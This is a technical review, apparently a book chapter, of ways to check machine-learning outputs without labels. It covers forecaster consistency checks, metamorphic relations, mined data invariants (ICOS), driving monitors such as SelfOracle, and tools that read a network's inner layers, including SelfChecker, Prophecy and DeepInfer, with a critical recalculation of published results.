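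| P(P) × P(Q given P) = P(P and Q) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The check on conditional probabilities, in the last row, predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Negation is the most obvious check, but on the news questions the forecasters that violated it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. This may be because a forecaster can pass the check by giving probabilities close to 50%.

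Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Better models tend to be better at everything, so some correlation would appear even if consistency had no special connection with forecasting. Paleka and colleagues got correlations only a little lower, 0.55 and 0.38, when they compared the Brier score with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models that has nothing to do with forecasting. A second way of scoring the same violations gave 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because including them would have inflated the correlations, and they warn that they tested too few forecasters to be sure that the trend will hold for later models.

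The connection between consistency and accuracy weakens when someone optimises for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them more consistent. This improved consistency on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or forecast accuracy. Earlier, Fluri and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

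These rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may give contradictory answers less often. The relations will still apply to newer models, because any forecaster's probabilities have to add up.

### Relations that don't hold

A violation proves an error only if the relation is valid. If the change to the input also changes the correct answer in a way the relation doesn't allow for, a network can answer both inputs correctly and still get a fail verdict. A fail verdict can be wrong about the pair as a whole only for this reason or because the tolerance is too tight.

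Whether a relation is valid depends on the task. The 180-degree rotation that Deng and colleagues used doesn't change the correct label for a photograph of a dog, but it turns a 6 into a 9, so a perfect digit reader would violate the relation on every 6 and every 9. Invalid relations are harder to notice in questions. If a tester writes the negation of "over half of the Senate" as "less than half", both statements are false when exactly 50 of 100 senators are women. Correct probabilities for the two statements would then add up to less than 1.

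Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens. Besides the relation that kept the object, they tried one that painted over the object and left the background. The network's answer should then change, or its confidence should at least fall. Two students checked 654 violations by hand, and only 64.1% were genuine. Of the 235 that were not genuine, 181 involved photographs with more than one object of the same class. If a picture contains two goldfinches and the tester removes one, "goldfinch" is still correct. In another 32 cases, part of the object was still visible (four cases had both problems).

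The relation that kept the object did much better, and 96.4% of its 1,069 violations were genuine. A second goldfinch doesn't matter for this relation, because one is enough. The 39 mistaken violations came from images that preserved only part of the object, such as the centre of a car wheel without its tyre. Both relations relied on people's annotations of where the object was, and Tian and colleagues blame imperfect annotations for most of the false alarms. An unlabelled image would usually have no such annotation, so software would have to find the object first, and its mistakes would create more invalid pairs.

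For language models, the usual remedy is to filter the questions. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and say they may have missed some that describe different events. Paleka and colleagues had thousands of question sets, so they used a language model to reject those that didn't have the intended logical structure. The verdict then depends on another model's judgment.

Li and colleagues propose a more formal screen, in which the tester has to answer six questions about a candidate relation before running it. The last column of the table applies these questions to the turned digit.

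| Criterion | Question | For a digit turned by five degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Physical basis | Why should the relation hold? | People read a slightly tilted digit the same way |
| Preconditions | What changes, and what must stay the same? | Only the angle changes, and only a little |
| Boundary conditions | Do the edges of the domain keep their meaning? | No stroke may leave the frame |
| Output mapping | Can the tester compare the outputs? | Yes, the two classes should match |
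| Metric and tolerance | How large a difference counts, and why? | Any change of class counts |
| Diagnosability | What can a violation mean, and what can't it mean? | At least one output is wrong, but it may be the copy's |

The tester then keeps the relation, keeps it only as a stress test, rejects it, or defers it until there is more evidence. A relation must also have a tolerance larger than the measurement error. Li and colleagues deferred a check that the fluid's mass stays constant because their way of calculating it produced apparent violations even in the reference data.

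Li and colleagues add four verdicts to pass and fail when checking a relation: "skip" for a missing precondition, "out of relation domain" for a changed input to which the relation doesn't apply, "numerical-tolerance issue" for a difference that could be measurement error, and "inconclusive" for insufficient evidence. Only a clear violation on an input where the relation applies counts as a failure.

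In the mirrored channel example, the cylinder in the real test data was 7.2 mm off centre, so mirroring the channel didn't give an equivalent one. The network violated the relation in all 180 tests, and without the screen a tester would probably have blamed the network. Li and colleagues treated these runs only as a stress test. They then built artificial channels that were exactly symmetric, and the network failed all 18 tests on those too. These failures were the network's fault, although the artificial channels had no cylinder and so were unlike its training data. The network's typical error in predicting one step ahead was only about 2%, so it had good average accuracy without having learned the symmetry.

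The screen's results also depended on the physics. For high-speed airflow around a wing, it rejected a rule that assumes constant density, because the density varied by a median factor of 2.25 across the flow. For another type of network, Li and colleagues accepted a relation that involves shifting the input sideways when the domain wrapped around at its edges, and all 24 tests passed. They rejected the same relation when the edges were fixed, because the shift would have changed the problem.

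Bad candidates seem to be common. Li and colleagues had three language models propose relations without seeing the criteria. A panel of models kept 4 of the 25 proposals, reduced 2 to stress tests, rejected 13 and deferred 6. But in a smaller trial, another panel judged 7 of 8 proposals valid. Its members agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict, which Li and colleagues attribute to the small sample. No human experts took part in either trial, so the figures are a poor estimate of how many proposed relations are invalid.

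## Regularities mined from the training data

Domain rules and metamorphic relations have to come from someone who knows the task well, whereas an algorithm finds data invariants in the training data. In ICOS, Guerriero and colleagues use a decision tree for this.

### From a tree to a list of rules

A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels. ICOS grows its tree with C4.5, an algorithm that Ross Quinlan published in 1993. C4.5 compares many possible tests, such as whether pixel 406 has a brightness below 157, and picks the one that best separates the classes. It then splits each of the two resulting groups in the same way, and repeats the process on the new groups. The final groups, called leaves, each predict the most common class among their training images. Guerriero and colleagues set a minimum of five images per group and turned off pruning,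 the step that removes branches likely to reflect chance patterns in the training data.

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule. One rule for MNIST has ten conditions and predicts a 1. MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels, numbered row by row from the top left, with values from 0 (blank) to 255 (full ink). Three conditions require ink at pixels 350, 406 and 489, which lie almost directly above one another near the centre. The other seven limit the ink elsewhere, although one limit is 253, which excludes almost nothing. If an image meets all ten conditions and the network outputs anything except 1, the verdict is fail.

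Many of the tree's rules are too unreliable to use, so ICOS filters them by two numbers:

- support = the number of training images that meet the rule's conditions
- confidence = the share of those images whose label is the class that the rule predicts

In a toy example, the training set has 300 ones and 300 sevens, and a tree tests three pixels. One of these, the top-bar pixel, is at the left end of a 7's horizontal stroke.

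| Top-bar pixel | Next test | Training images in the leaf | Prediction | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ink | lower-left pixel blank | 249 sevens, 1 one | 7 | 250 | 0.996 |
| ink | lower-left pixel has ink | 6 ones | 1 | 6 | 1.000 |
| blank | centre pixel has ink | 284 ones, 2 sevens | 1 | 286 | 0.993 |
| blank | centre pixel blank | 49 sevens, 9 ones | 7 | 58 | 0.845 |

For MNIST, Guerriero and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.99 and a support of at least 140. The rules with supports of 250 and 286 meet both requirements. The rule covering six ones (perhaps written with a flag and a base) has perfect confidence but too little support, and the rule with a support of 58 meets neither requirement.

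Suppose a user writes a 7 with ink at the top-bar pixel and none at the lower left. A retained rule predicts 7, so ICOS gives an output of 1 a fail verdict. If the 7 has a short bar and leaves both the top-bar and centre pixels blank, it matches only a discarded rule. ICOS then has no prediction to compare with the output, so any output passes.

ICOS checks its rules in order and applies the first that matches. Since the branches of a single tree don't overlap, this order matters only if someone simplifies the rules afterwards.

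Outputs often pass because no rule covers them, so a pass does not always mean that the output agrees with a reliable rule. For MNIST, Guerriero and colleagues chose the support threshold so that the retained rules covered at least half of the operational images, which means the data invariants could leave up to half unchecked.

### How a weak classifier can check a strong one

A decision tree that tests single pixels is usually a much worse classifier than a modern image network, but it can still be useful as a check because the filter keeps only the rules that are nearly always right. The toy tree classifies 588 of its 600 training images correctly (98%). Its two retained rules get 533 of 536 right (99.4%), while the discarded rules get 55 of 64 right (86%).

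The tree's reliability has to be compared with the network's on the same images. Suppose the retained rules cover 1,000 new images, and the tree and the network never misread the same one. If the tree misreads 5 and the network misreads 10, then 10 of the 15 fail verdicts are right. If the network misreads only 2, then 5 of the 7 fail verdicts are wrong. Digits that fit a crude pixel rule are probably clearly written, and the network is also more accurate than usual on such digits. A rule with 99% confidence may therefore be too unreliable to check a network whose overall accuracy is only 96%.

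An advantage of these rules is that a developer can look up which pixels triggered a fail verdict and judge whether the rule makes sense for that image.

### Why the confidence figures are too high

ICOS calculates confidence on the same images that C4.5 used to grow the tree. C4.5 searches for tests that produce pure groups, and without pruning it keeps splitting until the groups are pure or very small. Some leaves will be pure by luck, and their rules will be right less often on new images.

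Low support makes this problem worse. Guerriero and colleagues set the support threshold for each dataset at the median support of the rules that had reached a confidence of 0.99. The thresholds were 14 for CIFAR-10, 11 for a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 8 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A rule that covers 14 images reaches 0.99 only if it is right about all of them, since one mistake would lower its confidence to 0.93.

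Even on fresh images, 14 correct predictions out of 14 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 19%, at the 95% level. The limit is about 2% for 140 out of 140 and about 31% for 8 out of 8. The same confidence threshold is therefore much weaker for the photographs than for the digits.

Developers could avoid the bias by measuring confidence on images that C4.5 hasn't used. But the validation set for CIFAR-10 has only 2,500 images, compared with 24,000 for training, so a rule with a support of 14 would match only one or two validation images. The set is large enough to estimate how reliable the retained rules are as a group, but not to decide which ones to keep.

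### What the filter is worth

Guerriero and colleagues tested the filter by relaxing it in two steps. Dropping the support requirement raised the detection rate by about 6% on average and multiplied the false-alarm rate by up to five. Also dropping the confidence requirement raised the detection rate by about 26% over the original setting and multiplied the false-alarm rate by up to almost fifteen.

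The paper doesn't specify whether the increases in detection are relative or in percentage points, but they must be relative. On CIFAR-10, where the increase without any filter was 42%, ICOS already detected 61% to 69% of errors, so adding 42 points would give more than 100%.

The table shows approximate rates, calculated by applying the published increases to each dataset's average starting rates. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

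| Dataset | Both requirements | No support requirement | No requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77%, 0.8% | 84%, 4% | 93%, 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66%, 25% | 73%, 38% | 93%, 78% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 81%, 40% | 83%, 52% | 96%, 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80%, 25% | 82%, 49% | 98%, 81% |

These rates are for ICOS as a whole. Its domain and model invariants stayed the same, so the data invariants account for the changes along each row.

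For a network that reads 960 of 1,000 digits correctly, ICOS with both requirements catches about 31 of the 40 errors and raises 8 false alarms. Without the support requirement, it catches 34 errors and raises 38 false alarms. Without either requirement, it catches 37 errors and raises 113 false alarms, which is six more errors caught than with both requirements but over a hundred more false alarms.

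On photographs, the unfiltered version rejects about four out of five correct outputs, so its detection rates of 93% to 98% are unimpressive. Even with both requirements, ICOS rejects between a quarter and two-fifths of correct outputs on these datasets. The domain rules couldn't raise false alarms in these experiments, so all the false alarms must come from the data and model invariants.

Every setting of the filter involves this trade-off. Guerriero and colleagues explain that rules with low support and confidence describe rare training images, a kind that networks also tend to misclassify. Removing those rules reduces false alarms but also removes coverage where errors are most likely. They suggest that users choose a stricter or looser filter to suit their purpose. To choose well, users would need some labelled operational images to measure both rates.

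### Reconstruction error

Guerriero and colleagues liken their rules to the "mirror programs" that Qin and colleagues (2018) generate from the training data and use as pseudo-oracles. A mirror program resembles Davis and Weyuker's second version of a program, except that nobody has to write it by hand.

Other checks use the training data to judge only the input, without looking at the network's output. SelfOracle, the monitor for self-driving cars, is one of them. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, train an autoencoder on camera images from normal driving. If it rebuilds image x as x′, the reconstruction error is the average squared difference:

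error = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)²

Here W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel in every channel.

To set a threshold, Stocco and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors on normal images. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold so that 1% of the area under the curve lies above it. In their example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15, which puts the threshold at about 1.7 times the average error. SelfOracle also averages the errors over several recent frames, so that a single odd image doesn't cause an alarm.

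Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a simulator with three driving networks, adding rain, snow, fog and darkness that were absent from the networks' training data. Overall, SelfOracle predicted 77% of collisions and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. Its false-alarm rate under normal conditions was 1%.

Under unfamiliar conditions, SelfOracle raised many more false alarms, because the driving network often coped with those conditions. In one configuration, with a network called DAVE-2 and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, SelfOracle raised an alarm in 149 of the 196 short stretches of driving that led up to an accident. It also raised 304 alarms that no accident followed, so about two-thirds of its alarms were mistaken. The false-alarm rate was 13.4%, compared with 4.2% under normal conditions.

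The main criticism of SelfOracle, described in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is that its only connection with the driving network is their shared training set. SelfOracle would therefore give the same verdict on a rainy image for two networks trained on the same images, even if one drove much better in rain.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) add in *EvoEye* that a car can crash because its modules interact badly, even when no single input looks unusual. Their monitor reads the messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules. It learns from simulated drives which patterns come before a collision.

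In tests on highway and urban scenarios, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the new monitor recognised a larger share of dangerous moments than the strongest rival monitor, by 37.8 percentage points in one scenario and 29.8 in the other. That rival may not have used reconstruction error, so these figures don't measure how much worse reconstruction error is. The new monitor needs examples of collisions to learn from, while SelfOracle needs only normal driving.

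### Conformance constraints for tables

For data in tables, Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, look for combinations of columns that hardly vary in the training data. One of their examples uses flight records. For a daytime flight, the arrival time minus the departure time should equal the duration, apart from small errors in the records:

F = arrival time − departure time − duration

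For the four daytime flights in their example, F is 0, −5, 5 and −2 minutes. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation σ is 3.6. Fariha and colleagues allow values within four standard deviations of the mean, which here means from about −15 to 14 minutes. If a new flight's F lies a distance d outside this range, then:

violation = 1 − e^(−d/σ)

The violation is 0 inside the range (where d is 0) and approaches 1 far outside it. A flight whose times are off by 20 minutes is about 6 minutes outside the range, so its violation is about 0.80. A flight that leaves at 22:30 and arrives at 06:10 has an F of −1,438 minutes because the clock passes midnight, so its violation is almost exactly 1.

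Their software finds such combinations with principal component analysis, which ranks combinations of columns by how much they vary. Analysts usually keep the combinations that vary most, but Fariha and colleagues give the most weight to those that vary least, because a nearly constant quantity has the narrowest permitted range. The total violation is a weighted average over all the constraints.

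Fariha and colleagues also explain why breaking a constraint should affect the model. On daytime flights, arrival time equals departure time plus duration, so a model that uses the arrival time makes the same predictions as one that uses the sum. On an overnight flight, the two models can give different predictions, and there is no way to tell from the training data which one the learning algorithm produced. Fariha and colleagues call an input "unsafe" if two models can give the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs on that input. The prediction for an unsafe input may still be correct, since the algorithm may have produced the model that works for overnight flights.

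To test the constraints, they trained a linear model on daytime flights to predict how late each flight would arrive.

| Flights | Average violation | Average error of the predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, used for training | 0.02% | 18.95 minutes |
| Daytime, new | 0.02% | 18.89 minutes |
| Overnight | 27.68% | 80.54 minutes |
| Mixed | 8.87% | 38.60 minutes |

Violation and error rise together across the groups. In a sample of 1,000 mixed flights, all those with high violations had large errors, but so did a few with low violations. New daytime flights had almost no violation but an average error of nearly 19 minutes, so the constraints can't pick out the worst predictions among ordinary flights. The test also suited the method, because overnight flights break the relationship that the constraints had captured.

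In a further experiment, Fariha and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people from sensors on their bodies, using data from people lying, sitting and standing. They then mixed growing amounts of walking and running into the test data. The average violation and the loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.99. This is strong evidence that violations can signal a drop in accuracy for a whole dataset, but it doesn't show how well they identify individual mistakes.

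### Unusual inputs and misleading data

An unusual input can still get a good answer. Fariha and colleagues give the example of a flight-delay model that was trained only on short daytime flights but also works well on long daytime flights. A check that flags anything rare would flag all the long flights. Their constraints don't, because departure time plus flight duration still matches arrival time. The constraints can still cause false alarms when an input breaks a relationship that the model ignores. Linear constraints can also miss nonlinear relationships.

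The rules in ICOS do use the network's output, but they also handle unusual inputs poorly. Rare images tend to fall into small leaves, so they go unchecked if the filter removes the rules from those leaves and often get mistaken fail verdicts if it doesn't. The rules also refer to exact pixel positions. If a user writes a 1 a few pixels to the right, pixels 350, 406 and 489 may no longer contain ink, although the network may still read the digit correctly.

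How much this matters depends on how well the training data represent the operational inputs. Guerriero and colleagues call a training set representative if a classifier trained on it is about as accurate as one trained on a perfect set. Developers can't check this directly because nobody has a perfect set. Cheng and colleagues try to fill gaps in the training data by running new simulations of the kinds of situation where their monitor makes mistakes. With the same simulation budget, this improved the monitor's F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, by up to 13.2 points more than other ways of choosing simulations did. The method works because the simulator records every collision, which provides the labels, but a digit reader in use has no such source of labels.

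If 2% of the training labels are wrong at random, even a perfect rule that covers thousands of images will have a confidence of only about 0.98, so ICOS will discard it and the check will catch fewer errors. Systematic labeling errors are worse because the tree and the network both learn them, and the wrong output then passes the check.

The label swap between 2s and 7s has the same effect, and an output with the new, correct label would even be judged wrong. Guerriero and colleagues say that this weakness affects both the data and model invariants in ICOS, as well as SelfChecker, a tool that compares activity in a network's layers with the activity that training images produced. In their test of repeated assessment, the swap cut the network's accuracy from 86.0% to 70.0%, but the accuracy implied by SelfChecker's verdicts fell only from 87.9% to 86.8%.

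## Signals from inside a classifier

Developers generally need some labelled images to build model invariants from a network's scores or inner activity. After release, these checks use only what the network computes for each new image.

### Output scores

The last layer of the digit reader produces ten raw numbers, one per class, which can have any size. The softmax function turns them into ten positive scores that add up to 1:

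score of class c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_0) + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_9))

Here z_c is the raw number for class c. In a smaller example with three classes and raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1, the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Researchers call these scores softmax probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that outputs with a score of 0.84 are right 84% of the time.

The simplest check requires the network's highest class score, called the maximum softmax probability, to reach a set minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, the check rejects an output that labels an image of a 7 as a 2 with scores of 0.46 for 2 and 0.43 for 7.

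Many of a classifier's errors have high softmax scores. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) examined a network called VGG-16 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Of its wrong outputs, 75% had a highest score above 0.7 and 63% had one above 0.8, so requiring a minimum score of 0.8 would catch only about 37% of the errors. Xiao and colleagues conclude that softmax scores are unreliable, but these percentages don't prove it because they cover only the wrong outputs. If nearly all the correct outputs scored above 0.99, a minimum of 0.99 might catch most errors and raise few false alarms.

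ICOS uses all the scores instead of only the highest. Guerriero and colleagues run the network on the labelled validation images, record the full list of scores for each, and train a random forest on these lists. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. The trees, 100 in this case, vote on the answer. The forest learns which patterns of scores go with correct outputs and fails any output whose scores don't fit. It might learn, for example, that an output of 1 with a score of 0.6 is usually correct if the remaining 0.4 is spread across the other nine digits, but more likely to be wrong if the 7 has 0.35.

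The validation set has 2,500 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1,200 for the ImageNet subset and 5,000 for CIFAR-100. A good network misclassifies few of these images. The three MNIST networks classified between 96.4% and 96.8% of their validation images correctly, so each forest had only 80 to 90 errors to learn from. On CIFAR-10, each forest had about 760 to 940 errors.

The forest and the pixel rules together detected 13% of all errors on MNIST, compared with 58% to 72% on the three sets of photographs. Guerriero and colleagues report that, even on MNIST, the forest found some errors that the other invariants missed.

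### SelfChecker and the classes that layers imply

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, in which each number is the activity of one neuron. Kaya and colleagues found that a network sometimes reaches the right class in an inner layer and then changes it to a wrong one. Xiao and colleagues built on this finding with SelfChecker, which infers a class from each layer and compares it with the network's output.

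SelfChecker first runs the network on the training images and records every layer's activity, sorted by label. For each layer and class, it then estimates how common each pattern of activity is. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every recorded value and adds the curves up:

density(x) = (1 / mh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here m is the number of recorded values xᵢ, K is the bell curve and h sets its width. Suppose a layer had only one neuron, and its activity was 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on three images of a 1 and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on three images of a 6. If a new image produces 0.6 and h is 0.1, the density is about 1.0 for the 6s and 0.2 for the 1s, so SelfChecker infers a 6 from this layer. Real layers have many neurons, and SelfChecker shortens the lists by averaging groups of values and dropping neurons that hardly vary.

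Xiao and colleagues illustrate the result with two digits and a network that has three convolutional layers:

| Digit written | Output | First layer implies | Second layer implies | Third layer implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Some layers are misleading, as the third layer is for the 3. SelfChecker therefore uses the labelled validation images to choose layers separately for each class that the network can output. For each class, it tries every combination of layers and keeps the one whose alarms have the best F1 score.

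Sixteen layers can be combined in 65,535 ways. VGG-16 misclassifies about 1.1% of MNIST images, so a validation set of 10,000 contains roughly 11 errors for each output class, which is very few for comparing that many combinations. Some combinations probably score best by chance. But Xiao and colleagues measured SelfChecker's performance on separate test images, so these chance results would not inflate the published rates.

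After release, SelfChecker calculates the share of the chosen layers that imply the same class as the output, and prepares an alarm if that share is below one half. With all three layers chosen, the 6 would trigger an alarm because only one layer matches the output, and the 3 wouldn't because two do.

SelfChecker then uses other combinations of layers to propose an alternative class, which can overrule this result. If the proposed class matches the network's output, SelfChecker cancels any alarm. If it differs and there was no alarm, SelfChecker raises one.

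In 2021, Xiao and colleagues reported that SelfChecker raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong outputs and 2.04% of correct ones. These are averages over ten combinations of network and dataset, and the results varied a lot:

| Dataset | Networks | Network accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 98.9% to 99.4% | 62.5% to 74.3% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 3 | 92.1% to 93.8% | 41.6% to 51.8% | 0.5% to 1.0% |
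| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 80.5% to 92.2% | 49.3% to 61.9% | 0.6% to 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 66.8% to 69.5% | 81.0% to 84.2% | 6.6% to 7.1% |

For VGG-16 on MNIST, these rates mean about 84 of 113 errors caught and 31 false alarms in 10,000 images. Nearly three-quarters of the fail verdicts are correct, a good result for such an accurate network. Guerriero and colleagues later measured much higher false-alarm rates on most of their own networks, which were less accurate.

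Dissector, which trains extra classifiers on the inner layers, came closest in detection. It caught 60.13% of errors on average, but its false-alarm rate averaged 7.7%. SelfOracle, the monitor that judges only the input, caught 10.65%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this low rate to its design, which suits video, where successive frames differ little.

On driving data from the DAVE-2 network, SelfChecker caught 201 of 203 anomalies, while SelfOracle caught 156. SelfChecker also raised about 400 false alarms, two-thirds of its total alarms.

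### Rules about neurons

Prophecy, which Gopinath and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns a network's neuron activity into explicit rules. A rule has the form σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X)), where σ is a pattern of activity that input X produces and P is a property of the network's output F(X). An invented example is "if neuron 12 is above 0.8 and neuron 40 is at 0, the output is correct".

Developers had used Prophecy to repair and explain networks. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, were the first to use it to judge individual outputs. They run the network on labelled examples and record which outputs are right. Prophecy then builds a decision tree for each layer. These trees resemble the ones ICOS builds for pixels, but they test neurons, and their leaves predict "correct" or "incorrect". For a new input, each layer's tree gives one vote and the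 majority decides. A tie gives "uncertain".

According to Guerriero and colleagues, Ma and colleagues showed in 2019 that inputs of a given class activate a specific set of neurons. Ma and colleagues' method, NIC (neural network invariant checking), uses this idea to detect adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to make the network fail. Such an alteration can change the output while causing unusual activity in the inner layers. An ordinary, badly written 5 may cause no such activity, so good results on adversarial inputs are weak evidence that NIC can detect everyday mispredictions.

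Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed *surprise adequacy* in 2019 to help testers choose a varied set of inputs. The measure is high when the network's internal activity on an input is far from any it produced on the training data, and one version uses the same kind of density estimate as SelfChecker. It only ranks inputs, so a tester who wants a verdict has to add a threshold.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) makes the inner activity easier to interpret by using heatmaps to summarise the features that the network detects. For each class, developers build one heatmap from correctly classified images and another from adversarial images that the network wrongly put in that class. If a new image's heatmap overlaps more with the adversarial one, the verdict is fail. The paper also suggests using heatmaps to find ordinary mispredictions.

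### Preconditions computed backwards

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) starts from the network's weights instead of recorded activity. Its tool, DeepInfer, takes a condition the output should satisfy and works backwards to the inputs that would satisfy it.

A network with one input x and one layer might compute y = max(0, 0.5x − 1). If the output should satisfy y ≥ 0.95, then 0.5x − 1 must be at least 0.95, so the precondition is x ≥ 3.9. In a deeper network, the precondition for the last layer becomes the requirement on the output of the layer before it, and DeepInfer repeats the calculation until it reaches the input.

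With several inputs, the calculation is no longer exact. Suppose the layer computes y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the requirement is y ≥ 1. The true precondition is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, but DeepInfer derives a separate condition for each input, using a least-squares method that in this example would split the total evenly and give x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1. The input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0 violates the second condition, although its output of 2 exceeds the required minimum.

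DeepInfer therefore uses thresholds rather than rejecting an input for a single violation. It sets each threshold to the average violations for one column of the validation data. It then compares a new input's violations with these thresholds to reach a verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain".

A more basic problem is that checking an exact precondition for y ≥ 0.95 gives the same verdict as checking the output, because the precondition holds for exactly those inputs whose output is at least 0.95. Anything DeepInfer adds beyond a minimum score must therefore come from its approximations and thresholds, and it isn't obvious why those should separate right outputs from wrong ones. Confident predictions can also violate the requirement. If a network outputs the probability that a patient has diabetes, 0.02 is a confident "no" but falls below 0.95.

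Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 networks that make predictions from tabular data. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. When errors are the positives, recall normally means the share of errors detected, but the next study found the definitions behind these figures unclear.

### The 2024 replicability study

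Pinconschi and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results for DeepInfer and SelfChecker and then compared both tools with Prophecy on the same data. Two of the researchers had worked on Prophecy.

SelfChecker's published materials included only one network, for CIFAR-10. In the replication, SelfChecker caught 64.0% of that network's errors with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, close to the original 61.9% and 2.0%.

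DeepInfer was harder to reproduce. Its results for house prices and diabetes matched, but those for bank customers and credit risk didn't. For the bank data, even the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs differed. The credit scripts read some values from a file instead of calculating them. DeepInfer's developers attributed this to random variation between runs. Pinconschi and colleagues gave up on reproducing a second table, in which the counts of correct and incorrect outputs appeared to be reversed.

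DeepInfer and SelfChecker needed code changes to run on each other's data. DeepInfer couldn't process images, so Pinconschi and colleagues had it calculate preconditions for an inner layer and skip the layers it couldn't handle. SelfChecker crashed on tables until they adjusted its density estimates. Prophecy ran on both images and tables without changes.

To compare the tools, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four outcomes:

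MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Some earlier papers used "positive" to mean a correct output and others used it to mean an incorrect one, but MCC has the same value either way.

In the published results, DeepInfer did best on tabular data, with an average MCC of 0.41, compared with 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. SelfChecker did best on CIFAR-10. Pinconschi and colleagues concluded that the three tools have complementary strengths.

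But the counts behind these figures are inconsistent. One bank network made 202 errors, yet the table lists 597 true positives for DeepInfer, which would mean it caught 597 errors. In every row for DeepInfer and Prophecy, the true positives and true negatives add up to the number of outputs the network got right. This fits the study's definitions only if the true and false positives have been swapped. Such a mistake would also affect MCC, because it swaps only two of the four counts.

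The table shows the average MCC as published and after exchanging the two counts:

| Data | Networks | Test cases | DeepInfer, published | DeepInfer, recalculated | Prophecy, published | Prophecy, recalculated | SelfChecker, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 12 | 1,058 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Credit risk | 9 | 100 | 0.34 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
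| House prices | 4 | 146 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 77 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

DeepInfer loses its lead on tabular data. Its average over the 29 networks falls from 0.41 to about −0.05, which is no better than chance, while Prophecy's falls from 0.31 to 0.21.

For 16 of the 29 networks, SelfChecker's counts don't match the number of errors the network made. For example, all 12 bank networks are listed with 538 errors, although only two made that many. The published counts aren't enough to correct this, so SelfChecker's figures for bank customers, house prices and diabetes are unreliable. Its figures for credit risk and CIFAR-10 use the right number of errors.

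However, the credit data are a poor test. All nine networks got exactly 67 of the 100 cases right, probably because many of them classified every applicant the same way. If a network classifies every applicant as a good risk, finding its errors means finding the bad risks, which is the task it failed to learn.

On CIFAR-10 the corrected rates are easier to interpret:

| Tool | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | MCC |
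|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 63.6% | 2.6% | 0.69 |
| Prophecy, balanced examples | 72.8% | 18.8% | 0.47 |
| DeepInfer, modified for images | 76.3% | 48.9% | 0.22 |
| Prophecy, ordinary examples | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.20 |

DeepInfer rejects nearly half of the correct outputs. Prophecy performs poorly at first because the network made few errors on its training images, so the trees had few failures to learn from. Balancing the numbers of right and wrong examples makes Prophecy far more sensitive.

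SelfChecker gave the best verdicts on images, but it needed 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory to prepare for CIFAR-10, plus 23 minutes to check 10,000 images. Prophecy prepared in two minutes, checked the images in 26 seconds and used about a tenth of the memory.

Whether the tools catch different errors is still unknown. Pinconschi and colleagues could get only totals from SelfChecker's code, so they couldn't compare its results with the other tools' image by image. Two checks that do well on different datasets can still miss the same errors when used together.

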